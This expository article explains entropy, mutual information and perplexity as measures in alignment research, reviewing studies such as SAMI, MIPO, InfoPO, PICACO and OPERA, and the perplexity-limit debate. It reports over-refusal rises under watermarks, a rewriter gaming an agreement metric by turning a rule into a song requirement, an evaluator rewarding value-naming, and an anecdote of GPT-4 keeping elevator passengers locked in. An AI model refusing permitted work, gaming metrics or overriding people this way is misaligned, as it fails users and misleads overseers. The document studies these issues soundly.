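*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of adding such text. It examines how much reasonable interpreters disagree about whether a response obeys a written rule, and whether techniques from American law could reduce that disagreement.

Five open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules. The rules were adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. The measure of ambiguity was the entropy of the five yes-or-no verdicts. A unanimous panel scores zero, a 4–1 split scores 0.72 bits and a 3–2 split scores 0.97 bits.

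This entropy came entirely from differences between judges. Each judge always chose its most likely next token, so its verdict did not vary between runs. The entropy therefore does not measure the output uncertainty of any one model.

For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations. The most disputed rule required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. At least one judge dissented on it in 94% of conversations.

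He and colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations, and told all five judges to use the same interpretive strategy. They tried 12 strategies, most of them adapted from the canons that courts use to read statutes. One told the judges to stick to the ordinary meaning of the words, for instance, and another told them to consider the rule's purpose. Average entropy, in bits, was as follows:

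| Rule | No strategy | Lowest of the 12 | Highest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Giving the judges a shared strategy usually made them agree more. Of the 60 combinations of rule and strategy, 55 had lower entropy than the same rule without a strategy, two had the same and three had higher. The increases were at most 0.03 bits, about the margin of error.

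Some new disagreements don't show up in the averages. For the rule about humanity's benefit, 11 of the 12 strategies raised entropy more in conversations where the judges had agreed than they lowered it in conversations where the judges had disagreed. The overall average still fell because the judges had disagreed in most conversations.

### Fewer strategies can mean more disagreement

He and colleagues also give an incorrect theoretical reason to expect less entropy. They write that entropy can't rise if interpreters have to choose from a smaller set of strategies, "since the sampling space is smaller".

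Suppose there are four equally likely strategies. Three lead to the verdict "complies" and one leads to "violates", so the verdict's entropy is 0.81 bits. Banning two of the three that lead to "complies" leaves one strategy for each verdict, which raises the entropy to one bit.

The paper qualifies the claim by noting that models may not follow a strategy correctly and that some strategies did not consistently reduce entropy in the experiments. But the counterexample works even if every model follows its strategy perfectly. The paper also says that restrictions should narrow the space of possible interpretations "on average", which is closer to what the conditioning theorem supports. If we divide the four strategies into two pairs, one that splits 1–1 and one that always gives "complies", their entropies are one bit and zero, and the average of 0.5 bits is below the original 0.81. But someone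 who imposes a restriction picks only one group, which may be the one with more disagreement.

Entropy could not rise if the restriction left only one strategy and that strategy determined the verdict. In the experiments, the strategy did not determine the verdict, since the five judges often disagreed even when they all had the same one.

Another result in the paper supports the same conclusion. For each rule, the researchers gave one model the two strategies that produced the most disagreement, then added others one at a time. Entropy had almost stopped rising by the fifth strategy, and later additions often lowered it, so removing those strategies would have raised it.

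### When agreement means a clearer rule

In a second experiment, He and colleagues changed the rules instead of the judges. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, applied each of the 12 strategies in turn, giving 12 verdicts per conversation. A smaller model rewrote five rules that had produced a lot of disagreement. In the most successful version, they trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for agreement among the verdicts and partly for staying close to the original wording.

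Average entropy on new conversations fell from 0.27–0.41 bits for the original rules to 0.02–0.10 bits for the best rewrites. For each of these rewrites, a majority of human annotators found no substantial change in meaning. The judge, the strategies and the conversations stayed the same, so the new wording must have caused the fall. Together with the annotators' judgments, this is good evidence that the rules became clearer, at least to this model.

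The check on meaning is important. In another version, the smaller model proposed ten rewrites per round, and the procedure kept the one with the lowest entropy. The model was told to preserve the rule's core intent, but "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity" became a rule that every response must include an original "song or rhyme" promoting safe and positive behaviour. It is much easier to agree on whether a response contains a song than on whether it reduces long-term risks. The annotators gave this rewrite an average score of −0.86, on a scale where −1 means the meaning changed significantly and 1 means it was mostly preserved.

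Even a rewrite that passed the check may have changed what the rule requires. The original rule on torture and slavery required the model to "discourage and oppose" them. The new one required it not to "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 bits. A pasta recipe clearly satisfies the new rule, but arguably not the old one. Since most conversations have nothing to do with torture, this probably explains much of the fall. We can't tell from the entropy whether the rule's author wanted the model to actively oppose these practices or just not support them.

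Agreement also depends on who the judges are. Of the 56 rules, the five models disagreed most about the equality rule, but when Qwen2.5-32B applied different strategies to it, entropy never rose above 0.029 bits, the lowest of any rule. Conversely, the five models disagreed about the torture rule in only 24% of conversations, among the lowest rates, but it had the third-highest entropy when one model applied the 12 strategies. Similar judges may agree on a vague rule because they share a habit.

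As He and colleagues acknowledge, judges can agree on a reading of a rule that its author did not intend. They describe a conversation in which GPT-4 plays an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting humans come to harm. During a lockdown over a deadly virus, a couple asks to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shuts the doors to protect them and still keeps them shut sixteen hours later, when one passenger is crying. If every judge on a panel read the laws that way, the entropy would be zero, whether or not that reading was the intended one. Checking this requires comparing the judges' verdicts with those of the people who wrote the rule.

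## Mutual information: depending on a principle and obeying it

A model that follows written rules should respond differently when the rules change. Mutual information, the fall in uncertainty that appeared in Fano's inequality, measures how strong that dependence is. For any A and B,

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B).

The mutual information between A and B is zero when they are unrelated. It is also symmetric, so knowing A provides as many bits of information about B as knowing B provides about A.

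Work on alignment often uses a conditional version. If X is the user's query, C the principles in the prompt and Y the model's response, then

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C).

The first term measures how much the responses to a query vary when pooled across all the principles. The second measures how much they vary under each principle. A high score therefore requires responses that differ between principles but vary little under each one.

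Suppose a prompt asks for either a short or a long answer, with equal probability:

| What the model does | H(Y \| X) | H(Y \| X, C) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes a short answer | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Picks a length at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Obeys 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Always obeys | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Always does the opposite | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

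The model that always writes short answers has the lowest possible entropy and zero mutual information. Training it to obey the principle would raise its pooled entropy from zero to one bit, so a rise in mutual information does not imply a fall in entropy.

Variety can rise in practice too. In *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, Nam, Li and Jaques (2026) trained five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to make their responses depend more on facts about the user. This reduced the overlap among each model's outputs, although only slightly in the largest, whereas ordinary supervised fine-tuning increased the overlap in all five.

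### How SAMI works

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) turned conditional mutual information into a training method in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, or SAMI. It needs no human ratings or model answers:

1. A language model writes some principles and their opposites. For dialogue, the principles were helpfulness and harmlessness. Pairing each principle or its opposite with the other gives four "constitutions".
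2. For each query, the software picks two constitutions, and the model in training writes a response under each.
3. The model calculates the log-probability of both responses under both constitutions, which gives a two-by-two grid.
4. Training makes each response more probable under its own constitution than under the other, and makes each constitution favour its own response.

Here is a grid with invented probabilities. Real ones are far smaller, but only their ratios matter.

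| | Response written under "be brief" | Response written under "be lengthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under "be brief" | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Probability under "be lengthy" | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Dividing each entry by its row or column total gives 0.8 for the matching pairs. The loss is the average of −ln of those shares, or 0.22 nats. If the principles made no difference, every share would be 0.5 and the loss would be 0.69 nats. The difference, 0.47 nats or 0.68 bits, is an estimated lower bound on the mutual information, which cannot exceed one bit with two constitutions.

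Training for too long can make the model produce gibberish, so Fränken and colleagues ran three short rounds of two, four and six updates. Each round started from the original model but used responses written by the model from the previous round.

GPT-4 then judged which of two responses better followed the desired principles, which were helpfulness and harmlessness for dialogue, and concision and completeness for summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the SAMI-trained model won. Mistral 7B Instruct is the ordinary post-trained version of Mistral 7B.

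| Model and task | Against its own base model | Against Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, helpfulness queries | 66% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B, harmlessness queries | 77% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B, summaries | 71% | 47% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, summaries | 63% | 65% |

Mistral 7B Instruct wrote the principles for the summaries in these runs, and the results were similar when Claude 3 Opus wrote them. In another experiment, Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 varied principles, such as writing like a pirate. It beat its base model in 60% of comparisons on those principles and in 63% on five new ones. With a reasoning step before each summary, the figures were 68% and 67%.

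### The obedient model and the contrary model

Mutual information measures how much a model's behaviour depends on a principle, not whether the model obeys it. With two equally likely principles, a model that always obeys scores one bit, and so does a model that always does the opposite, because in both cases we can predict exactly what the model will do from the principle. Mutual information doesn't depend on which response goes with which principle, much as entropy doesn't depend on which behaviour is most common.

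SAMI's grid doesn't distinguish the two models either. Suppose the contrary model writes a long answer under "be brief", and that answer is four times as probable under "be brief" as under "be lengthy". Suppose also that the short answer it writes under "be lengthy" is four times as probable under "be lengthy" as under "be brief". The grid and the loss are then the same as before.

SAMI, however, starts from a pretrained model, and Fränken and colleagues assume that this model's likelihoods already link principles, at least weakly, to the behaviour the words ordinarily describe. Training strengthens that link. For example, a model that obeys 60% of the time and one that obeys 40% of the time both have 0.03 bits of mutual information. Obeying slightly more often raises the first model's score but lowers the second's. Whether training for higher mutual information increases obedience therefore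 depends on the pretrained model.

A fixed outside reader would separate the two models more reliably. Suppose a second model reads each response and predicts which principle was in the prompt, giving 90% probability to the one the response appears to obey. With two equally likely principles, the average of 1 + log₂(probability given to the true principle) is a lower bound on the mutual information. This bound is 0.85 bits for the obedient model and −2.32 bits for the contrary model, although the true mutual information is one bit for both. This works only if the reader interprets the principles in their ordinary sense and doesn't change along with the model. SAMI's reader is the model itself, so the restarts and the small number of updates matter.

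A model that follows its principles perfectly will still behave badly if the principles are bad. One of the four dialogue constitutions included instructions to give vague answers and to "Disregard ethical and legal integrity". SAMI gives that constitution the same weight as the helpful and harmless one, and Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could help train models to follow harmful principles. They introduced the preference for good behaviour themselves, by choosing the helpful and harmless constitution for the test and showing it to the judge. They also edited the dialogue principles for length and, to keep the model from learning to be evasive, discarded training responses that began with "I'm sorry".

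### How much the pretrained model contributes

Nam and colleagues compared a fixed reader with a changing one. Their method, MIPO, takes a model's response to a prompt and pairs it with a response that the same model wrote for a different prompt, or for the same prompt without the right facts about the user. It then runs DPO with the matching response as the preferred one. In theory, this rewards

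log [p(response | prompt) / p(response)],

where both probabilities come from a fixed copy of the starting model. For comparison, they used reinforcement learning to reward a similar ratio calculated by the model in training.

On one set of real users' preferences, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a win rate of 63.5% when the prompt simply included the facts about the user. MIPO raised this to 78.8%, while rewarding the changing ratio lowered it to 39.7%. Nam and colleagues suggest that a model can raise the changing ratio by altering its probabilities without improving its responses.

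The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed reader, because the two methods also use different training algorithms. SAMI, which Nam and colleagues also ran, has no fixed reader but often performed nearly as well as MIPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the changing ratio beat MIPO on all three sets of users when they combined it with scores from a language-model judge, but those scores added information about which responses were good.

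MIPO also improved performance on questions with right answers, although it didn't use those answers in training. Average accuracy on four mathematics and multiple-choice tests rose from 37.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.2 1B, and from 91.7% to 92.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. This is probably because a model's answer to a question is more often right for that question than an answer it gave to a different one. The results are fairly good evidence that mutual information can guide training towards better behaviour when the starting model can already do the task to some extent.

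However, a response that depends more on the query is not always better. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the preferred response had higher mutual information with the query in some cases, and the rejected one did in others.

The pretrained model can also fail to grasp ordinary meaning, even of a word as common as "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested six open models on pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and "An animal that can fly is a". For Mistral 7B, the model that SAMI trained, adding the negation shifted the scores towards the right answer in 95% of cases, so the output nearly always depended on the negation. But the model obeyed the negation, scoring the right answer above the wrong one, in only 45% of cases.

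Newer models still make this mistake. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked which city is not the capital of Spain. SAMI would struggle to correct this error because it always takes the most likely response. If a model answers "Madrid" to both versions of the question, the grid contains two identical responses and no useful contrast.

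In some tasks, it is a fault for a model's position to depend on how the question is worded. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked models whether they agreed that people in a moral dilemma "should" or "should not" take some action. Four small open models disagreed about three-quarters of the time with either wording, agreeing with "should" 24% of the time and disagreeing with "should not" 77% of the time.

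Pooled across the dilemmas, the mutual information between the wording and an "agree" or "disagree" answer is therefore almost zero. If we convert each answer into a verdict on the action, the mutual information between wording and verdict is about 0.21 bits, whereas a coherent judge's verdict would not depend on the wording. Human coders found that this conversion overstates how often models endorse an action, so the true effect of wording is probably smaller. Elkins and Chun also tested opinions about proposals, not obedience to instructions.

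The choice of principles can matter more than how strongly a model's responses depend on them. In *ENIGMA*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) added a SAMI-style loss to reinforcement learning on a one-billion-parameter model. Two runs that differed only in their sets of principles reached similar estimates of mutual information, 0.094 and 0.102 nats. The TruthfulQA score rose from 38% to 50% in the first run and fell to 24% in the second. With one run per set and a score based on word overlap, this is weak evidence about which principles work best. But a developer who compared only the mutual information would have slightly preferred the run that lowered the TruthfulQA score.

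### Following principles without giving better answers

In *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, Govande (2025) tested SAMI on a wider range of tasks, including coding, mathematics and role-play. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B did not give enough signal to learn from, so Govande took the training responses from the post-trained version. Some of the link between principles and behaviour in this experiment therefore came from earlier post-training.

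When GPT-4 judged how well responses followed the principles, the SAMI model beat a supervised fine-tuned model in 58% of comparisons and a DPO model in 57.5%. When GPT-4 judged overall quality without seeing any principles, all the win rates were between 49% and 51%. Govande expected this, because SAMI magnifies the differences between responses to opposing principles and does not separately train the model to improve their quality.

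A second experiment used two principles, "think step by step" and "write in LaTeX" (a typesetting language), to try to improve Mistral 7B's mathematics. SAMI raised accuracy on grade-school problems by 1.1%, compared with 3.2% for supervised fine-tuning on the desirable responses. Govande attributes the smaller gain to SAMI giving both principles equal weight, although step-by-step reasoning matters far more for getting the answer right. A choice of typesetting can contribute as much mutual information as a choice of reasoning method.

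### Preference labels in InfoPO

*InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applies conditional mutual information to ordinary preference data. Here C is a label for whether people preferred or rejected a response. The paper shows that DPO's loss has the same form as a contrastive estimate of I(Y; C | X), the kind of estimate that SAMI uses.

InfoPO replaces that estimate with another one. For each pair of responses, its loss is

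−ln p(preferred) + p(rejected) / p₀(rejected),

where p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ is the probability under a fixed reference copy. The change addresses a known problem with DPO, which can make the preferred response less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. DPO's push against a rejected response includes a factor of 1/p, which grows as the response becomes rarer, while InfoPO's includes 1/p₀, which stays fixed. If the probability has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001, the factors are 1,000 and 10.

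On grade-school mathematics, Llama 3 8B scored 49.1% after InfoPO and 38.7% after DPO. Mistral 7B scored 32.1% and 21.8%, although two other methods did slightly better than InfoPO on that test.

The information about good behaviour comes from the preference labels. If someone swapped every label, the mutual information between responses and labels would stay the same, but InfoPO would train the model to give the responses that people had rejected. Training changes how well the model's probabilities separate preferred responses from rejected ones, but it doesn't change the mutual information between a fixed set of responses and their labels. If a model gave only preferred responses, their mutual information with the label would be zero, because the label would never vary.

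### The value evaluator in PICACO

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PICACO*, leave the model's weights alone and search for a better instruction to put in its prompt. The goal is to make responses express several values at once, such as benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. Their objective is a quantity called total correlation:

I(v₁; Y | X) + … + I(v_K; Y | X) − I(V; Y | X).

Here v₁ to v_K are the individual values and V is the whole set. The formula rewards the information that responses carry about each value and subtracts the information they carry about the whole set, which Jiang and colleagues treat as redundancy.

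They can't calculate this directly, so they approximate it with two scores. GPT-4o-mini rates how well a response reflects each value, and a similarity measure penalises text copied from examples of those values. The procedure samples responses, keeps those with the best scores, and searches for an instruction that makes such responses more likely. It repeats these steps for up to ten rounds.

GPT-4o scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses on a five-point scale. For the four values above, the average score rose from 3.41 without a value instruction to 3.79 with PICACO's. For eight values covering helpfulness and harmlessness, it rose from 3.89 to 4.26, slightly below the 4.29 of another method that also searches for instructions.

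GPT-4o-mini is the fixed outside reader, and its ratings supply the information about good behaviour. A response that expressed the opposite of tradition could be highly informative about whether tradition was a goal, but it would get a low rating. The method therefore avoids the contrary solution as long as the ratings reflect the values correctly.

An evaluator can still reward the wrong thing. Jiang and colleagues found that some responses scored highly on values such as tradition by naming them and adding generic remarks, even when they had little to do with the question. The team therefore weighted those scores by relevance, which total correlation does not require.

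## Perplexity: predicting text and behaving well

Entropy and mutual information do not depend on which responses are good, but perplexity can, because it measures how well a model predicts a particular text. Low perplexity can be evidence of alignment if someone chose that text as an example of good behaviour, but it usually isn't if the text is a sample of the internet or the model's own output. Any claim about perplexity therefore needs to specify where the text came from and which model scored it.

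### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Suppose that 70% of the web pages answering some question get it right and 30% repeat a popular myth. A model gives the right answer a probability of 99% and the myth 1%. Its surprise is 0.014 bits at a page that gets it right and 6.64 bits at a page that repeats the myth. The average over all the pages is

0.7 × 0.014 + 0.3 × 6.64 = 2.00 bits.

This average is the cross-entropy. If p(x) is the share of text x in the data and q(x) is the model's probability for it, the cross-entropy is the sum of p(x) log₂(1/q(x)) over every x. We can write 1/q(x) as 1/p(x) times p(x)/q(x). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

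cross-entropy = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)) + Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)).

The first sum is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce. The second is the KL divergence, the extra surprise from predicting with q when the data follow p. It is zero only if p and q match. In the example, the entropy of the web pages is 0.88 bits and the KL divergence is 1.12 bits.

For longer texts, researchers average over tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". We take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for the other tokens and average the results. This average is called the log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or log loss, and perplexity is its exponential. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9,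 the loss is 0.34 nats and the perplexity is 1.41. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 10.

Here are three models that answer the question about the myth. For simplicity, each answer is a single token.

| Probability of the right answer | Model's own entropy | Cross-entropy on the web pages | Perplexity on the web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
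| 70% | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 2.00 bits | 4.0 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 4.66 bits | 25.2 |

The first model predicts the web perfectly and therefore repeats the myth 30% of the time. The second predicts the web less well but is much better aligned if the target is to tell the truth. Training that turned the first model into the second would lower its entropy and raise its perplexity on web pages.

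Real training can also lower a model's entropy and raise its log loss. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that instruction tuning does both. "Entropy calibration" here means that the two quantities are equal, as they are for the first model in the table, which is different from the model's confidence matching its accuracy. A gap between them shows that the model no longer matches the text, but not whether the change is an improvement. Turning the first model into the third would also lower entropy and raise log loss.

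### Perplexity as a measure of capability

The best-known recent use of perplexity is a proposal to slow AI development down. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would therefore track progress by how well base models predict text, and published OpenAI's own figures to start the process. They come from a set of OpenAI's internal source code that the models had not seen in training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists them along with the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level:

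| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | under 0.8 | under 2.23 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

The differences look small because they are averages per token. At a loss of 0.99, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token is 37%, and at 0.76 it is 47%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the lower loss makes the correct text about ten billion times more probable.

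Pachocki expects more abilities that would change the field to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know which ones. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

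On this view, lower perplexity is a reason for more caution. A model that predicts text better has learned more about whatever produced the text, and people can use that knowledge to help or to harm. For example, a model that predicts code better could be better at fixing security holes or at exploiting them.

Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low the loss can go. The cross-entropy identity explains why this is difficult to know, because the floor is the entropy of the text itself. When two models predict the same text, that entropy cancels out, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their KL divergences. But how much that difference matters depends on the floor. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable loss. If it were 0.20, the same step would remove only a seventh.

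Perplexities are also hard to compare when models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total surprise of 100 nats, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25 nats, and their perplexities are 2.72 and 3.49, although neither predicts the passage better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

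### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One drawback is that developers measure loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning. Kaplan says this later stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code, and be "helpful, honest, and harmless", among other things.

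This matters even more for alignment than for capability. If a developer trains one copy of a base model to refuse dangerous requests and another to comply with them, both assistants have the same pretraining loss, because the developer measured it before either existed. The loss therefore can't be evidence that one is better aligned than the other.

Kaplan's figures concern capability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports how several OpenAI models scored on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

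| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities, not a maximum.

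Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would give companies an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A lab could then comply with the limit and still produce a more capable but less safe model.

Open-weight models give some idea of how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open reasoning models, capability at a given base-model perplexity has risen 52% as fast as capability at the open frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

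Kaplan would instead combine a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about how well loss tracks capability, but both treat a low loss as a possible reason for more safeguards, not fewer.

### When a model scores its own output

Developers can also measure the probability a model assigned to its own response. If they sample without changing the probabilities, p and q are the same distribution, so the KL divergence is zero and the average surprise equals the model's entropy. A model that always gives the same harmful answer has a perplexity of 1 on its own output, the lowest possible value.

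Perplexity might still help in choosing between several responses to one prompt. If training has made good responses more probable, the most probable one might be the safest. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, considered choosing responses this way to repair damage caused by watermarks, which are statistical patterns used to detect machine-written text.

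They studied two watermarks. The first, KGW, uses the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then raises the scores of the green ones. A detector counts the green tokens in a text. The second, the Gumbel watermark, replaces the random numbers used in sampling with numbers calculated from a secret key and the preceding tokens. This leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. But with a fixed key, a prompt always produces the same response, so the watermark, like a temperature of zero, removes output uncertainty without changing the model's weights.

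Both watermarks made four assistants less truthful on TruthfulQA. Phi-3-Mini's refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2% under KGW and 43.5% under Gumbel. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests, but its unsafe responses rose by 1.2% under KGW and 3.9% under Gumbel. These shifts remained after Verma and colleagues controlled for the rise in perplexity, so less fluent text does not fully explain them.

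Choosing the response with the lowest perplexity did not solve the problem. Verma and colleagues found that perplexity and alignment were only weakly correlated, which made the choice "equivalent to random guessing". Sampling two to four responses and using a separate reward model to choose the best one largely restored truthfulness, safety and helpfulness. The reward model had learned from judgments of quality, which perplexity reflected only to the extent that training had already built them into the model's probabilities.

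This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding by Shen and colleagues that safe refusals of jailbreaks had lower token entropy than harmful responses. Shen and colleagues compared two kinds of response to one kind of prompt, while Verma and colleagues also wanted truthful answers and fewer needless refusals. A preference for probable text may favour a stock refusal, which is appropriate for a jailbreak but not for a harmless question. That would weaken the overall correlation, although differences between the models and the watermarks could also be responsible.

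### Scoring an assistant's output with its base model

People have often used probability as a rough guide to the quality of text from general language models. But even for these models, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, describe earlier findings that quality rises with probability up to a point, then falls. That point is close to the entropy of a model trained on human text, which suggests that good writing is about as surprising as ordinary writing.

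Tan and colleagues argue that the relationship becomes negative when the text comes from a preference-trained model and the base model scores it. Their starting point is a formula for the ideal result of RLHF:

p₊(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here p(y) is the base model's probability for response y, r(y) is the reward for y, and p₊(y) is the probability of y after training. A smaller β gives the reward more influence, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

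Suppose two responses are equally probable after training, but the base model gave the first a probability of 20% and the second 5%. For the products to be equal, exp(r/β) must be four times as large for the second response, so its reward must be higher by β ln 4, or about 1.39β.

The same reasoning applies to averages. Taking logarithms gives

ln p(y) + r(y)/β = ln p₊(y) + ln Z.

In a large sample from the trained model, the average of ln p₊(y) is close to the negative of that model's entropy. The average of the left-hand side is therefore nearly constant, so a sample with a higher average log-probability under the base model must have a lower average reward. Tan and colleagues report this trade-off in simulations and in publicly available RLHF-trained models.

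The trade-off is narrow in scope. In a very large ordinary sample, the average log-probability and the average reward each settle near a fixed value, so the theorem describes the small differences between samples. The constant also includes the trained model's entropy and Z, so the theorem does not let us compare two models trained differently. "Quality" here means the reward model's score, so if flattery is rewarded, the samples that score highest are the most flattering ones.

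The argument also doesn't imply that confidence in a response is a bad sign. The two responses in the example have different probabilities under the base model but the same probability under the trained model, so a report that "low-perplexity responses were worse" is incomplete unless it names the model used to compute perplexity. The weak correlation that Verma and colleagues found doesn't settle whether the trade-off is real, because they were looking for a way to select good responses to a prompt, not comparing the averages of whole samples.

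### Perplexity on a good reference

The evidence is stronger when the text is an example of the target. If only one response is acceptable, the target's entropy is zero, so the cross-entropy equals the KL divergence between the target and the model. The model's surprisal on that response then directly measures how far the model is from the target.

The two models had the same ethical entropy of 0.17 nats, but one gave aligned help 96% of the time and the other only 4%. With aligned help as the reference, the surprise is 0.04 nats for the model that usually gave it and 3.22 nats for the model that rarely did.

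In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) use this idea to train models for creative writing, which has no answer key. Each training prompt comes with a reference response. The model writes out its reasoning, and the software checks how probable the reference is after each step. A step earns a reward if it contains a phrase of reconsideration, such as "wait" or "but", and raises the probability of the reference. A second reward compares several complete attempts at the same prompt and ranks them by how probable they make the reference.

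The step reward counts successes but ignores their size. Suppose the log-probability of the reference starts at −120, rises to −119 after a step with "wait", drops to −125 after an ordinary step, and recovers to −124 after a step with "but". The model earns credit twice, though its reasoning has made the reference less probable overall. The ranking of complete attempts should discourage this, since an attempt that ends at −124 would rank below one that ends at −115.

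OPERA also uses perplexity without a reference. To create training examples, the larger model Qwen3-32B generates several next steps at each point of reconsideration, and the software keeps the one that gives the lowest perplexity for the whole text so far. Jiang and colleagues reason that the most probable continuation is the most logically consistent. That may be true, but a familiar mistake can also be probable, so this part of the method relies on Qwen3-32B already reasoning well.

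After the full procedure, Llama 3.1 8B's average score on writing and mathematics tests rose from 18.47 to 40.97. The model outscored GPT-4o on two groups of writing tasks, 30.08 to 21.52 and 49.83 to 38.02. The reference reward cannot be credited with the whole gain, because the model first trained on 20,000 examples of reasoning from the larger model and also received rewards for correct mathematical answers. Language models graded the writing, although the team had avoided such judges during training because of their biases. The results are still compatible with the idea that perplexity becomes useful once it is tied to a good text, but they concern writing quality and provide no evidence about safety.

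A single reference can also be too narrow. Many good poems could be written about autumn, and a model that wrote a different one might give the reference a low probability. If the target is a distribution, the references have to be a fair sample from it. Cross-entropy on such a sample is lowest when the model matches the distribution, so a model that put most of its probability on one good poem would score badly.

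### Perplexity on safety training data

Safety training data, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, is an imperfect reference for measuring perplexity. Low perplexity on the refusals shows that the model assigns high probability to their wording. Before training, this can help a developer choose examples close to how the model already writes, which should require smaller changes to its weights. After training on the same examples, low perplexity may show only that the model has memorised them, so a fair test needs examples it was not trained on.

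Even on new examples, low perplexity does not mean that the model will refuse. The software scores a refusal by giving the model the preceding words and measuring the probability it assigns to the next one. Once a response has begun "I'm sorry, but I can't", the rest is easy to predict, so a model can score well on a refusal even if it would not have begun that way itself.

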